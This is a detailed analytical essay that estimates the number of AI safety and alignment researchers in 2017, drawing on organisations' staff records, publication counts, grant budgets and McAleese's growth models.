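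### How much filtering the names need

In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), Leech reported that AI Watch listed 778 people. He warned that the list had "lots of false positives", including people who worked on other existential risks or were no longer active. He also noted that its last big update had been in 2018, so most of the 778 were probably already listed when SoerenMind made the September count. SoerenMind had 75 names outside MIRI, about a tenth of AI Watch's total.

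Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours later tried to filter the AI Watch database systematically. His post *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (2023) explains how he reached the 80,000 Hours estimate of 400 people. For each organisation, he looked at how many staff the database listed in total and in 2022, and how many were researchers. He then judged how many FTE were working directly on the risk, leaving out people who were only building towards such a role. This gave an average of 196 FTE for technical work, the lowest of his three averages for that category.

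Hilton's 90% confidence intervals were 76 to 536 FTE for technical work and 51 to 359 for governance and strategy. He thought the figures could be too low if AI Watch was missing organisations, or too high if it counted people twice or included people who had left. He estimated support staff from the ratio of researchers to staff at the organisations with enough data, and got a range of 2 to 2,357 people.

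A similar estimate for 2017 would have the same problems and rely on even older dates. If its middle value were 50 and its uncertainty were proportionally the same as Hilton's for technical work, the range would be about 19 to 133, which includes both 30 and 100.

Leech's own count in 2020 was much smaller, at about 300 people, roughly half of them in strategy and policy. In *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research* (2022), the forum user tlevin put the number of technical researchers at 100 to 200. Leech called this a serious undercount, and tlevin replied by questioning Leech's figures for individual organisations. Leech had counted 40 people at MIRI, whose research staff page listed nine, and 41 at CHAI, which had 24 staff in total.

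Leech explained that he had included CHAI's doctoral students and relied on his contacts for the MIRI count. The disputed figure of 34 people at FHI also came from his count. He thought he had included the participants in a research training programme that he had expected to grow but which did not. Some of the disagreement was therefore about people who had never joined the field, and the rest mostly about students, policy researchers and staff whom outsiders could not see.

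### Authors on the Alignment Forum

Leech also used authorship to find researchers. He counted 94 people who had posted since late 2018 on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss technical alignment. To his knowledge, 37 of them were full-time. Most of the other 57 contributed alongside another job or a degree, or were people whose circumstances he didn't know.

The match with SoerenMind's 37 is probably a coincidence. SoerenMind counted MIRI's researchers separately, while Leech would have included any who posted on the forum. Leech's figure omits company researchers who wrote papers but never posted there. It is best read as a minimum for late 2018 to mid-2020, and it cannot show how many of the 37 were already working full-time in 2017.

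He also found longer lists. Larks, a pseudonymous writer who compares AI safety charities for donors, reviewed the research from 2019 and included about 110 AI researchers who had published that year. The 80,000 Hours Google group had 400 members, but almost all of them were junior. Leech described the field as having many hobbyists, which made it much easier to find participants than people who did the work for a living.

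### Counting papers

Two collections of publications cover 2017, but neither directly gives a headcount. For *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022), Kirchner, Smith and colleagues gathered posts from the Alignment Forum and papers from arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before formal publication. The number of articles rose from fewer than 20 a year in 2017 to more than 400 a year by 2022. Part of this increase reflects a new place to publish, because the forum opened only in 2018. Researchers who had shared ideas privately or on other websites could add to the total without doing more research.

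The graph also leaves out much of the literature that Kirchner and colleagues collected, including 372 full-length manuscripts from outside arXiv. For arXiv papers, they started with an existing bibliography by Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel, so the two collections are not independent. Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (2020) lists about 360 formal publications from 2016 to 2020 by organisations with a safety focus, or 72 a year on average. The list covers policy and forecasting as well as technical work. Riedel and Deibel included a paper only if concern about advanced AI had motivated it, and excluded any that its authors would probably have written without that concern.

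They warned that papers from outside the safety organisations were much harder to find. In 2019 they had 73 technical papers from safety organisations and 92 from all organisations, so about a fifth came from elsewhere. Their total for 2017 can also fall over time, because they dated a preprint by its first appearance but changed the date once a journal or conference published it. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a decision theory paper by Levinstein and Soares, was available in 2017 but moved to 2020 in the database for this reason.

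One way to estimate the number of researchers from the number of papers is to use a ratio from a later year. Leech found about 50 paper-sized pieces of work in the 2019 review by Larks, or one for every 2.2 researchers. At that ratio, fewer than 20 articles in 2017 would mean fewer than 44 authors. If two-fifths of them worked full-time, the same share as on the Alignment Forum, there would be at most 17 or 18 full-time researchers. This is below the lowest figure from the budgets and is probably too low.

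A count of recent authors would miss some full-time researchers, who can easily go a year without publishing, especially near the start of a doctorate or a long project. It would also miss some who keep their results private. Riedel and Deibel noted that by 2020 MIRI, one of the oldest organisations in the field, did not publish its research by default. The Alignment Forum did not let all its users credit co-authors until 2019, so some early posts may name only one of several contributors.

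Other features of authorship raise the count. Kirchner and colleagues found that most researchers had fewer than five articles, while a few had more than 60. Someone with one article may have spent a month or years on alignment. Their collection also includes papers with more than 60 authors, such as *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* by Bommasani and colleagues (2021). Counting all of that paper's authors as alignment researchers would add more people than Piper thought worked full-time in the field in 2018.

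Lists of authors, like budgets, don't clearly separate alignment from adjacent research. The most prolific author in the group of articles that Kirchner and colleagues labelled "agent alignment" was Sergey Levine, with 55 articles, ahead of Stuart Russell, with 23. Levine is known mainly for research on how robots learn. Much of his work is useful for alignment, but a count of people who worked on alignment full-time would probably leave him out.

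## What the organisations' own records show

An organisation knows whom it employs, so its staff announcements and annual reports avoid some of the mistakes that outsiders make. The records of six groups suggest that they had the equivalent of 22 to 40 full-time technical alignment researchers at the end of 2017. The figures for the two oldest institutes, MIRI and FHI, are fairly firm. Most of the uncertainty comes from CHAI, where students and interns came and went, and from the companies, which seem to have published no headcounts of their safety staff.

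### MIRI

The best estimate is that MIRI had 10 or 11 research staff at the end of 2017. In an appeal to donors, MIRI (2019) reported that it had added eight since then, and that a ninth would start in February 2020 and bring the team to 20. The 20 includes someone on a six-month trial, so the 2017 figure is 11 if MIRI counted that person among the nine and 10 if it did not. Its 2017 appeal implies almost the same number, since MIRI planned to hire around ten people and expected this to roughly double its research staff.

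The announcements of individual hires are also consistent with 11. MIRI had seven technical researchers in September 2016. MIRI (2017) announced that Sam Eisenstat and Marcello Herreshoff would start in April 2017, and *2017 in review* (MIRI, 2018) lists four more recruits: Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Jesse Liptrap and Nick Tarleton. That makes 13, so at least two people must have left for the total to be 11. The researchers on MIRI's machine-learning agenda did leave for other projects during the year.

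Some of the 11 may not have been technical researchers by the standard of the 2016 count, which left out the director, Nate Soares. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reports that by April 2017 Soares had handed over much of the management to spend more time on research, so MIRI may have started to count its director as part of the team. MIRI's *Our Team*, a much later staff page, also lists Katja Grace of AI Impacts under research staff, although Grace studies social and historical questions about AI. Without Soares and Grace, the figure would be nine.

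Liptrap and Tarleton joined as software engineers, and MIRI counted them as research staff. A count limited to people with doctorates would include Liptrap but not Herreshoff, who had a bachelor's degree, or Benson-Tilsen, who was on leave from a doctoral programme.

The figure of 11 also helps to complete SoerenMind's September 2018 count, which gave no number for MIRI. MIRI announced two new full-time research staff in a 2018 recruiting update. If nobody else had joined or left, MIRI then had 13 researchers, which would bring SoerenMind's full-time total to 50, the same as Piper's.

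MIRI spent just under $2.1m in 2017, which fits a team of this size. If it had nine researchers on average, halfway between seven and 11, it spent about $230,000 per researcher, close to the $250,000 used to convert the field's budgets into headcounts. MIRI's forecasts were less reliable. It expected to spend $2.25m when it planned the year in April, but only $1.9m when it appealed to donors in December. By then, high staff turnover had left it with fewer new researchers than it had budgeted for.

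Grants are a less useful guide to the number of researchers. Open Philanthropy aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget, and MIRI expected to spend most of the money on salaries, for engineers and support staff as well as researchers.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had more staff than MIRI had researchers, but far fewer of them did technical work on alignment. In its review of 2016, FHI reported that it had grown by a third, to around 24 people, including research associates and support staff. That number probably also included a biotechnology policy specialist and two philosophers whom FHI had recruited to set up a separate institute for effective altruism.

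The Future of Humanity Institute's (FHI's) quarterly updates are more useful because they group researchers by subject. The *Q2 2017 FHI Quarterly Update* (2017) lists Stuart Armstrong, Eric Drexler, Owain Evans, Jan Leike and three interns under "AI Safety". Leike was an FHI research associate but worked at DeepMind, which leaves three FHI researchers besides the interns. An undated FHI job advertisement also mentions three researchers on technical work, besides Bostrom.

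Counting the interns would double this figure to six. Girish Sastry, William Saunders and Neal Jean were helping Evans work on ways to prevent catastrophes while training reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error. They may have left by December, but the Future of Humanity Institute was still advertising an AI safety internship around the end of the year, so others could have replaced them.

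Technical and strategy work overlapped. Drexler worked on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a machine-learning system, but was also writing a general account of how AI might develop as a collection of services. Evans spent part of the year on a survey that asked AI researchers when they expected machines to match human abilities. Toby Ord, whom FHI listed under strategy, collaborated with DeepMind on AI safety.

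The same update lists eight people under macrostrategy and AI strategy, including an intern and Farquhar, who was about to leave for a doctorate. A later Future of Humanity Institute update describes work by Carl Shulman on AI policy and Ben Garfinkel on international governance. Replacing the intern and Farquhar with these two keeps the count at eight. The count falls to six without Ord and Anders Sandberg, who spent much of their time on other subjects, such as a book on existential risk and the question of why nobody has found alien civilisations.

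FHI also helped run a research group on the global politics of AI, with eleven research members and more than thirty volunteers at the end of 2016. Counting the research members as staff would more than double the number of strategy researchers. Most of these members presumably had other jobs or were students, so a count of full-time posts should leave them out.

### CHAI

The best figure for CHAI comes from one of its members, who made a quick count for 2018 of the equivalent of 8 to 11 alignment researchers at the Berkeley branch. The member had to allow for doctoral students who arrived in August and for summer interns, some of whom stayed longer.

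A count taken in December 2018 would include a student who arrived in August as one whole person, although that student did less than half a year's work in 2018. It would miss a summer intern who worked for three months. The range of 8 to 11 seems to be a rough average over the year, and it leaves out anyone at CHAI's other branches.

CHAI probably had fewer researchers at the end of 2017, because the students who came in August 2018 had not yet arrived. If it grew by a third in between, as FHI did in 2016, it had about 6 to 8 researchers at the end of 2017. If it did not grow, it had 8 to 11. A range of 6 to 11 covers both cases, but it depends on one person's memory and a guess about growth.

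CHAI's website may not show how many of its people worked full-time on alignment. In December 2017, a reviewer who compared AI safety organisations for donors urged CHAI to keep the site more up to date. Even a complete staff page would not show how professors divided their time. Pieter Abbeel, for example, co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, on whether a machine would let people switch it off. In 2017 he also co-wrote a paper on how robots can learn by imitation.

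### DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain

Farquhar's figures for the end of 2016 are still the best starting point for the companies: three or four FTE at DeepMind, 1.5 at OpenAI and 0.5 at Google Brain. Other records show that these teams were active, but not how large they were. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) reported that its researchers and DeepMind's held weekly meetings and a monthly seminar on technical safety. FHI had also hired Leike in 2016, but he moved to DeepMind soon afterwards.

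Safety papers list their authors but not how much time each spent on safety. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind, had six authors, including Christiano and Amodei of OpenAI and Leike and Shane Legg of DeepMind. Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, must have had many other duties. Laurent Orseau of DeepMind wrote *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) with Armstrong, but that does not show whether Orseau worked on safety full-time.

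Grants to companies can be an even worse guide to staff numbers than grants to non-profits. *Timeline of AI safety* includes a $30m grant from Open Philanthropy to OpenAI in 2017. At Farquhar's rate of $300,000 per researcher per year, this would have paid 100 researchers for a year, almost twice OpenAI's total staff at the time.

The teams probably grew in 2017, but it is hard to know by how much. If the company teams doubled, as spending across the field had in each of the two previous years, DeepMind had up to eight FTE, OpenAI three and Google Brain one, or 12 in total. If they did not grow, the total was five. Farquhar's forecast for industry spending implies seven.

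Company teams are still hard to count. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), a Bloomberg column published in March 2026, gave a "rough estimate" of safety staff at the leading AI companies. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, the figure was about 373 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. Mentat objected that the count left "safety" undefined, although alignment research, policy and the moderation of harmful content are different jobs. Farquhar's count of one or two people at OpenAI was a similar share of its 55 staff in 2017, but it covered a narrower kind of work.

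### Smaller groups

The reviewer who criticised CHAI's website published a comparison of safety organisations every December. The 2017 and 2018 reviews compared each organisation's papers with its budget but did not count its researchers. FHI asked to be left out of the 2017 review. The budgets still put some limits on how large the smaller strategy groups could have been.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which Seth Baum and Tony Barrett ran, spent about $117,000 in 2017, roughly the cost of one researcher. It also studied other risks, such as nuclear war. AI Impacts had a budget of around $60,000 and used part-time researchers. Together, the two groups probably had one to three full-time equivalents.

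Without a staff list by subject, any count of alignment researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) would be little more than a guess. CSER had an annual budget of about £750,000, and the reviewer estimated that a bit less than half went on AI risk. That could pay for several researchers, but CSER also spent money on workshops and public outreach. One of its researchers, Yang Liu, worked on the mathematics of decision theory, which some people would count as technical alignment research.

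The reviewer's other measure, published papers, is even less useful for estimating staff numbers. MIRI published almost nothing in 2018, even though its research team was growing.

### People who are easy to count twice, or not at all

Adding up the names on every organisation's list would make the field look too large, because some people appear on several lists. The four people described here would be counted ten times in total. Leike worked at DeepMind, was a research associate at FHI and became a research adviser to MIRI, as MIRI (2017) announced in its February newsletter. The Future of Life Institute's *EVA Participant BIOS* (2017), a set of workshop biographies, describes Andrew Critch as a research fellow at MIRI and a visiting postdoctoral researcher at CHAI. MIRI's *May 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reports that Ryan Carey, an assistant research fellow at MIRI, took on a second affiliation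 with CSER. Grace worked for AI Impacts and appeared on MIRI's staff page, and FHI also described her as one of its researchers.

Staff turnover causes a similar problem. Jessica Taylor was doing research at MIRI in April 2017 but had left by December. A list of everyone who worked at MIRI during the year would include both Taylor and the people who arrived later, even though they were never all there at once. Counting only the staff on a fixed date, such as 31 December, avoids this.

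Adding all the doctoral students interested in alignment to the staff of the research institutes could count some people twice. For example, MIRI's later staff page describes Demski as completing a doctorate at the University of Southern California, and Benson-Tilsen as on leave from one at Berkeley.

The number of interns also depends on the season. In the summer of 2017, MIRI ran trials to train software engineers as research engineers, which led to one hire. A July count might have included all the participants, of whom only the one hired should still appear in a December count.

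Authors who did not belong to a safety team are the largest group. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* had four authors, including Evans. David Abel had been an intern at FHI, and John Salvatier worked for AI Impacts. Counting all four authors as FHI researchers would give four people where FHI had one. The overcount would be much larger across the whole literature. The reviewer found about 95 papers on the topics of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 agenda by Amodei and colleagues. If each paper had three authors who appeared on no other paper, that would be 285 people, many of whom probably had no particular interest in advanced AI.

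### A low and a high total

None of these organisations combined its staff count with the others', so the totals below are a new calculation from the figures above. They cover technical research only. The low column excludes FHI's interns and assumes the company teams did not grow in 2017, while the high column includes the interns and assumes the teams doubled.

| Organisation | Low | High | How firm the figures are |
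|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 9 | 11 | Firm; MIRI's own later figures, with doubt about two people |
| FHI | 3 | 6 | Firm for named researchers in mid-2017, less so for interns in December |
| CHAI, Berkeley branch | 6 | 11 | Weak; one member's count for 2018, adjusted for growth |
| DeepMind | 3 | 8 | Weak; an unconfirmed figure for 2016, with assumed growth |
| OpenAI | 1.5 | 3 | Weak, for the same reason |
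| Google Brain | 0.5 | 1 | Weak, for the same reason |
| Critch, at both MIRI and CHAI | −1 | 0 | Depends on whether both counts included Critch |
| **Total** | **22** | **40** | |
| CSER | no figure | no figure | Some technical work, but no list of staff by subject |
| Other universities and independent researchers | no figure | no figure | Outside these organisations' records |

The columns combine full-time equivalents for CHAI and the companies with headcounts for MIRI and FHI, though most of those people seem to have worked full-time. Excluding doctoral students would lower both totals, but the CHAI count does not separate students from other researchers.

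The high total exceeds the low one by 18 people, and CHAI and the three companies account for 12 of them. A dated list of DeepMind's safety team and a count of CHAI's students in December 2017 would therefore narrow the range far more than better records from MIRI and FHI, which would have little effect.

Strategy research adds six to eight people at FHI and one to three at the two smaller groups, for a total of 29 to 51. Todd's figure of 30 researchers is close to the middle of the technical range. Piper's 50 is ten above the top of that range, so if Piper's source counted people at the end of 2017, at least ten of them must have worked outside these six organisations. If the source was SoerenMind's list, some of the difference is growth during 2018.

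## Later models that reach back to 2017

Few records from 2017 list safety researchers by name, but people have since compiled fuller lists of the organisations. A back-projection estimates the field's earlier size from a later list and an assumption about growth. Stephen McAleese, who writes about AI safety on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, compiled one list in 2022 and another in 2025. Estimates based on his tables range from about 35 to 110 full-time technical researchers for 2017, and those based on his growth rates go as high as 131. Most of the spread comes from the assumption about how large each organisation was when it was young.

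### The two datasets

*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, September 2022) put the number of technical researchers at 277 full-time equivalents. The figure includes research engineers and analysts as well as scientists. McAleese used each organisation's own staff page where he could. Otherwise, he asked people who worked there, counted the people named on its publications or looked at LinkedIn.

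His range for the total was 99 to 558, which he got by adding up the organisations' lower bounds and then their upper bounds. This range is probably too wide, because the true total would be near either end only if his estimates were wrong in the same direction for almost every organisation.

To estimate growth, McAleese used a separate table of 18 groups, with their founding years and their sizes in 2022. He assumed each group had grown in a straight line from zero in its founding year to its 2022 size. He then fitted an exponential curve to the yearly totals, which gave growth of about 28% a year since 2000.

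The two 2022 tables don't quite match. After readers commented, he cut MIRI from 15 researchers to 10 and CHAI from 30 to 25 in the main table, but the growth table still has the older figures. The growth table also leaves out GoodAI, a company he put at 10 researchers.

McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (September 2025) lists 70 technical organisations with 629 FTE, 604 of them at the 67 organisations still active. He found the organisations partly with Google's AI search tool Gemini Deep Research, then visited their websites. He described each final number as an intuitive guess based on the organisation's team page, LinkedIn and research output.

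This time he counted each organisation at its current size for every year since its founding. The fitted growth rate was 21% a year. The list covers more kinds of work than the 2022 one, including AI security and tests for dangerous capabilities, but this hardly affects the figure for 2017 because the groups in those categories all started later.

### Straight lines and constant sizes

McAleese showed his yearly totals only as points on graphs, so the 2017 figures below are new calculations from his tables. With straight-line growth, a group's size in 2017 is its 2022 size multiplied by its age in 2017 and divided by its age in 2022. For example, the growth table dates DeepMind to 2012, so it was five years old in 2017 and ten in 2022, which gives 10 of its 20 researchers. CHAI was one year old in 2017 and six in 2022, which gives 5 of its 30.

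| Group in the 2022 growth table | Founding year | Size in 2022 | 2017, straight-line growth | 2017, constant size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 2000 | 15 | 11.6 | 15 |
| FHI | 2005 | 10 | 7.1 | 10 |
| DeepMind | 2012 | 20 | 10.0 | 20 |
| CHAI | 2016 | 30 | 5.0 | 30 |
| OpenAI | 2016 | 20 | 3.3 | 20 |
| Jacob Steinhardt's and David Krueger's university groups | 2016 | 15 | 2.5 | 15 |
| **Total** | | **110** | **About 39** | **110** |

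The four groups founded in 2016 account for most of the difference. They have 65 people in total if their size stayed constant, but only 11 if it grew linearly.

The straight-line total does not change much when the model's inputs or starting point are adjusted. Using the corrected sizes for MIRI and CHAI lowers it to about 35, and adding GoodAI, which the 2025 table dates to 2014, brings it back to about 39. In 2025, McAleese described the old model as starting each organisation with one person instead of none, which would make the total 44.

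The estimate of 11.6 researchers for MIRI in 2017 is close to the 9 to 11 that MIRI's records imply for the end of that year, but this is partly luck. MIRI expected to have 20 research staff by February 2020, well above either of McAleese's figures for 2022, so it grew quickly and then shrank. If the line ends at the corrected 2022 figure of 10, it gives only 7.7 researchers for 2017.

The choice of assumption matters even more for non-technical work, which the 2025 dataset covers in a second table. The organisations in that table that existed by 2017 had 114 FTE that year if their size stayed constant, and about 20 if they grew in a straight line. The 114 includes 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but someone who worked there commented that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant to the governance of advanced AI. The constant-size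 totals for technical and non-technical work add up to 224 people in 2017, more than twice Wiblin's maximum.

### Running the growth rates backwards

A simpler method is to start from a recent total and divide by the growth rate for each year back to 2017:

- From 2022: 200 ÷ 1.28⁵ ≈ 58
- From 2025: 604 ÷ 1.21⁸ ≈ 131

The 200 is roughly where McAleese started his forecast for later years. Both results only approximate his fitted curves, because a fitted curve need not pass through the total for its last year. He later reported that the 2022 curve predicted 484 researchers for 2025, and projecting that figure back at 28% annual growth gives 67 for 2017. The 2025 curve is harder to reconstruct. Going back two more years from 131 gives about 90 people in 2015, but McAleese estimated about 50 for that year.

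McAleese's 2022 result also depends on which total he projects from. His main estimate of 277 would give 81 researchers in 2017. Todd's total of 100 would give 29, close to Todd's own figure of 30, so their estimates differ mainly because McAleese counted more people in 2022.

Even McAleese's lowest result, 58, is well above the 39 from the straight lines. The curve has a single growth rate for more than two decades, but the straight-line totals rise slowly until 2016 and much faster afterwards, so a smooth curve through them is too high in the middle.

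Back-projection from a total also lets mistakes about new organisations change the estimates for years before those organisations existed. The first version of the 2025 dataset listed Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. McAleese corrected this after a reader pointed it out, and the total for active organisations fell from 620 to 604. The correction lowers the back-projection for 2017 from 135 to 131, even though his table dates Apart Research to 2022. The totals for individual organisations don't have this problem, so they are a better guide to 2017 than the curves.

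### A recollection from 2015

One commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, who had been around the field in 2015, thought its estimate for that year was too high. He would have guessed that at most 30 people were then doing what he considered research on existential risk from AI.

McAleese agreed that his figure of about 50 was too high, and blamed the assumption that organisations stay the same size. He gave the example of DeepMind, which has 30 safety researchers in the dataset from 2010 onwards. The table has 56 people at organisations that existed in 2015. Without DeepMind's 30, the total is 26, which is within the commenter's limit.

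The recollection is one person's guess about a date ten years earlier, and he may have included strategy researchers. It is still a useful check on the constant-size total for 2017. If the field had 30 people in 2015, it would have had 49 in 2017 if it grew by 28% a year, or 72 if it grew as fast as Farquhar's figures for technical spending. To reach 110, it would have had to grow almost fourfold in two years.

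In the same reply, McAleese suggested a more realistic rule, in which each organisation starts with one person and grows linearly. Applied to the 2025 table, this rule gives about 25 people for 2015, which passes the commenter's test, and about 43 for 2017. He warned that the rule would be wrong for organisations that grow rapidly and then stop growing. It would underestimate their early headcounts.

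### Why the estimates for past years rose

Another commenter noticed that McAleese's estimate for 2016 had risen from fewer than 50 technical researchers in the 2022 post to more than 100 in the 2025 one. The commenter thought McAleese might be discovering people each year who had long been in the field. If so, he was probably missing others, and the commenter calculated that the true number in 2025 could be 50 to 100% higher than his estimate.

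McAleese attributed the increase to adding organisations and to assuming that their size was constant instead of growing in a straight line. Applying each growth assumption to both tables separates the two effects. For organisations that have closed, the straight line ends in the year they closed.

| Technical researchers in 2017 | Straight-line growth from zero | Constant size |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 growth table | 39 | 110 |
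| 2025 table | 35 | 110 |

The change of assumption accounts for the whole increase. Both tables give the same total at constant size, and the newer table gives a slightly lower total with straight-line growth. The assumption also explains the increase for 2016, the year the commenter asked about. For that year, both tables give about 25 people with straight-line growth and about 110 at constant size.

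McAleese added organisations that existed by 2017, but the additions were small and other changes cancelled them out. GoodAI, Owain Evans's group Truthful AI, the agent foundations group CORAL and the academic Roman Yampolskiy add 11 people, assuming their sizes stayed constant. Higher figures for DeepMind and the two university groups add another 19, while lower figures for CHAI, OpenAI and MIRI subtract 30.

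The increase is therefore weak evidence that McAleese was undercounting the field in 2025. The commenter who suggested a correction of 50 to 100% mistook a change in the model for a discovery of uncounted people. Readers' remarks about particular organisations are better evidence of an undercount. For example, a member of CHAI estimated that it had 18 technical FTE, compared with McAleese's 10, and another reader thought that DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, compared with his 30.

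If both readers were right, their corrections would add 18 people to the constant-size total for 2017 but only five or six to the straight-line total. Assuming straight-line growth reduces the effect of errors in current size, especially for young organisations.

The fitted curves changed in a similar way. Replacing the old model's prediction for 2025 with the newer total of 604 raises the back-projection for 2017 from 67 people to 84, and also lowering the annual growth rate from 28% to 21% raises it to 131. The growth rate has the larger effect, and it is lower largely because of the new assumption that organisations were at full size from the beginning. This makes the early field look bigger, so it appears to have grown less since.

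### What founding dates miss

Both models count safety researchers from the year an organisation began, but a company may not have a safety team until years later. Business Insider reported that DeepMind had hired Viktoriya Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega into its AI safety group, and that it was unclear when the group had been formed. If DeepMind's straight line starts in 2016, when most of the team arrived, its 2017 count falls from 10 researchers to 3.3, which is much closer to Farquhar's figure. The total for the field falls from 39 to 33.

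The founding date is less misleading for OpenAI, where Dario Amodei led the safety team from 2016. But assuming the company's safety staff stayed constant would still put 15 or 20 people there in 2017, when it had at most a few.

Both datasets also give 2016 as the founding year for Steinhardt's and Krueger's groups, which seems too early. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* records a $1.1 million grant in December 2019 that would let Steinhardt fund students. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) describes Krueger's laboratory at Cambridge as new and him as recently appointed to the faculty. In *Diary of a Doomer*, an account of his years in the field, Krueger says he started his doctorate around 2016, about when AI safety was becoming a recognised research area.

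McAleese acknowledged that these two founding years were rough guesses, but thought the model was fairly robust to them. That was true of the 2022 model, which gave the two groups only 2.5 people in 2017, about what one would expect if each man was working alone. But the constant-size model is sensitive to them, because the 2025 dataset gives the two groups 24 people in 2017, more than a fifth of the total. The dataset also counts three people at Truthful AI from 2016, although Evans was at FHI in 2017 and should already be in FHI's figure.

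Other errors make the estimates too low. A list of organisations compiled in 2022 or 2025 can easily leave out a group that had closed by then. The 2025 dataset records only three closures (MIRI's technical research, FHI and a group at New York University), all in 2024. At least one other group probably stopped working on technical safety before then. A university team that moved to another subject when its FLI grant ran out would also leave no organisation for McAleese to find.

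University projects can also be missing because they never had a name. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research* describes a four-year project that the foundation began funding in October 2017. Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan would each spend about 20% of their time on it, with help from four graduate students. If the students worked on it full-time, that is about 4.4 FTE, more than the straight-line model's 2017 estimate for OpenAI. Neither dataset has a separate row for the project, though the figure for CHAI may include some of these people.

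The 2017 figure includes no independent researchers. The 2022 growth table covers them with a row for 50 people on the Alignment Forum, but this row starts in 2018, when the forum opened. Some of the people who posted there in its first year were probably already working on alignment in 2017.

The row for independent researchers makes up 21% of the researchers in the 2022 growth table. If their share of the field was the same in 2017, they would add about 10 people to the straight-line total, bringing it to 50. This is probably too many. McAleese later replaced the row in his main table with a more careful count of 80 people. That count included students and participants in training programmes such as MATS, which he dates to 2021 in his 2025 table. The 2025 table has no equivalent row and lists only a few individuals by name.

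## Researchers in adjacent fields: who was left out

The usual counts for 2017 leave out researchers who worked on similar problems for other reasons. Academics with FLI grants are the hardest to classify, but their grants could have paid for at most about 14 full-time technical researchers beyond those at the main organisations. Counting by topic instead of motive has a far larger effect. By topic, about 2,200 papers from 2017 would qualify as AI safety research, while Kirchner and colleagues collected fewer than 20 articles on alignment for that year.

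### Where the line fell

A change too small for people to see can make a neural network misread an image. Fuxin Li, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had a grant from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) to study this weakness. The project summary in FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched* describes ways to estimate when a network is likely to be wrong, so that a robot would not act on a bad prediction. It does not mention superintelligence or other advanced AI. Under Farquhar's rule, Li counted because of the grant, but a researcher who did the same work without one and had no interest in advanced AI did not.

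A similar boundary applied inside companies. Chris Olah, at Google Brain, worked on interpretability and co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Farquhar included Olah's work in the half-post allotted to Google Brain, but would not have counted someone at the same company who built similar tools to debug a product.

These counts rarely include people who worked on bias. One example of such work concerns word embeddings, the lists of numbers that software learns from large amounts of text to represent words. By 2017, researchers had found embeddings that associated programming with men and housework with women, and had worked out how to remove part of the association. The software had learned something its designers did not want, which is at least loosely an alignment problem, but people could work on it without worrying about advanced AI.

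A definition based on topic would include all these people. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks trends in published research, defines AI safety research as work on making AI systems perform their intended functions in real-world conditions with minimal harmful side effects, so a researcher's motives don't affect whether their work counts.

The table applies four rules to these cases. "Full-time only" is Piper's rule, and SoerenMind's total of 75 was a headcount.

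| Researcher in 2017 | Farquhar's budgets | Full-time only | Headcount | ETO's definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness researcher with no interest in advanced AI | No | No | No | Yes |
| Academic with a small FLI grant | Yes, in proportion to the grant | Rarely | Yes | If the topic fits |
| Interpretability researcher at a company, partly concerned with safety | Part of a post | No | Yes | Yes |
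| Researcher removing bias from word embeddings | No | No | No | Yes |

A researcher could receive an FLI grant without being motivated by advanced AI. Riedel and Deibel applied a stricter test of motive and substance, so they would probably have rejected some papers that Farquhar's rule would include.

### The FLI grants

Open Philanthropy, which added $1.186 million to Elon Musk's donation, considered the Future of Life Institute (FLI) grants the first aimed explicitly at mainstream academic work on AI safety. Applicants asked for a total of $105 million, according to the *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016), and FLI turned down more than 250 of them. Those applicants had all proposed research on keeping AI safe and beneficial, but an unsuccessful application would not have put them in anyone's count.

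The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has reported the total it awarded as $7 million, $7.1 million and, in its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, $6.5 million. The 37 amounts in the annual report add up to $6.70 million. They divide into Farquhar's categories as follows.

| Type of grant | Number | Amount (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 21 | $3.41m |
| Research on strategy, ethics, law and economics | 11 | $1.35m |
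| Nick Bostrom's strategy centre | 1 | $1.50m |
| Conferences and education | 4 | $0.45m |
| **Total** | **37** | **$6.70m** |

Technical research therefore received 51% of the money. Some of Farquhar's classifications are debatable. He classed Daniel Weld's project on ethical limits for planning software as technical, but put Vincent Conitzer's attempt to build moral judgement into an AI system under ethics. He put David Parkes's research on coordinating large numbers of AI systems under strategy, although much of it was about algorithms. Moving Conitzer's and Parkes's projects to the technical group would raise its share to 57%.

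Open Philanthropy reviewed the programme after a year and a half and found that individual projects received an average of about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect one graduate student to cost. This surprised Open Philanthropy, but FLI had told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. For example, in *New funding for AI Impacts*, Katja Grace (2015) expected $49,310 from FLI to pay for a part-time researcher on her AI Impacts project for about a year, with a little left over for workshops and the website.

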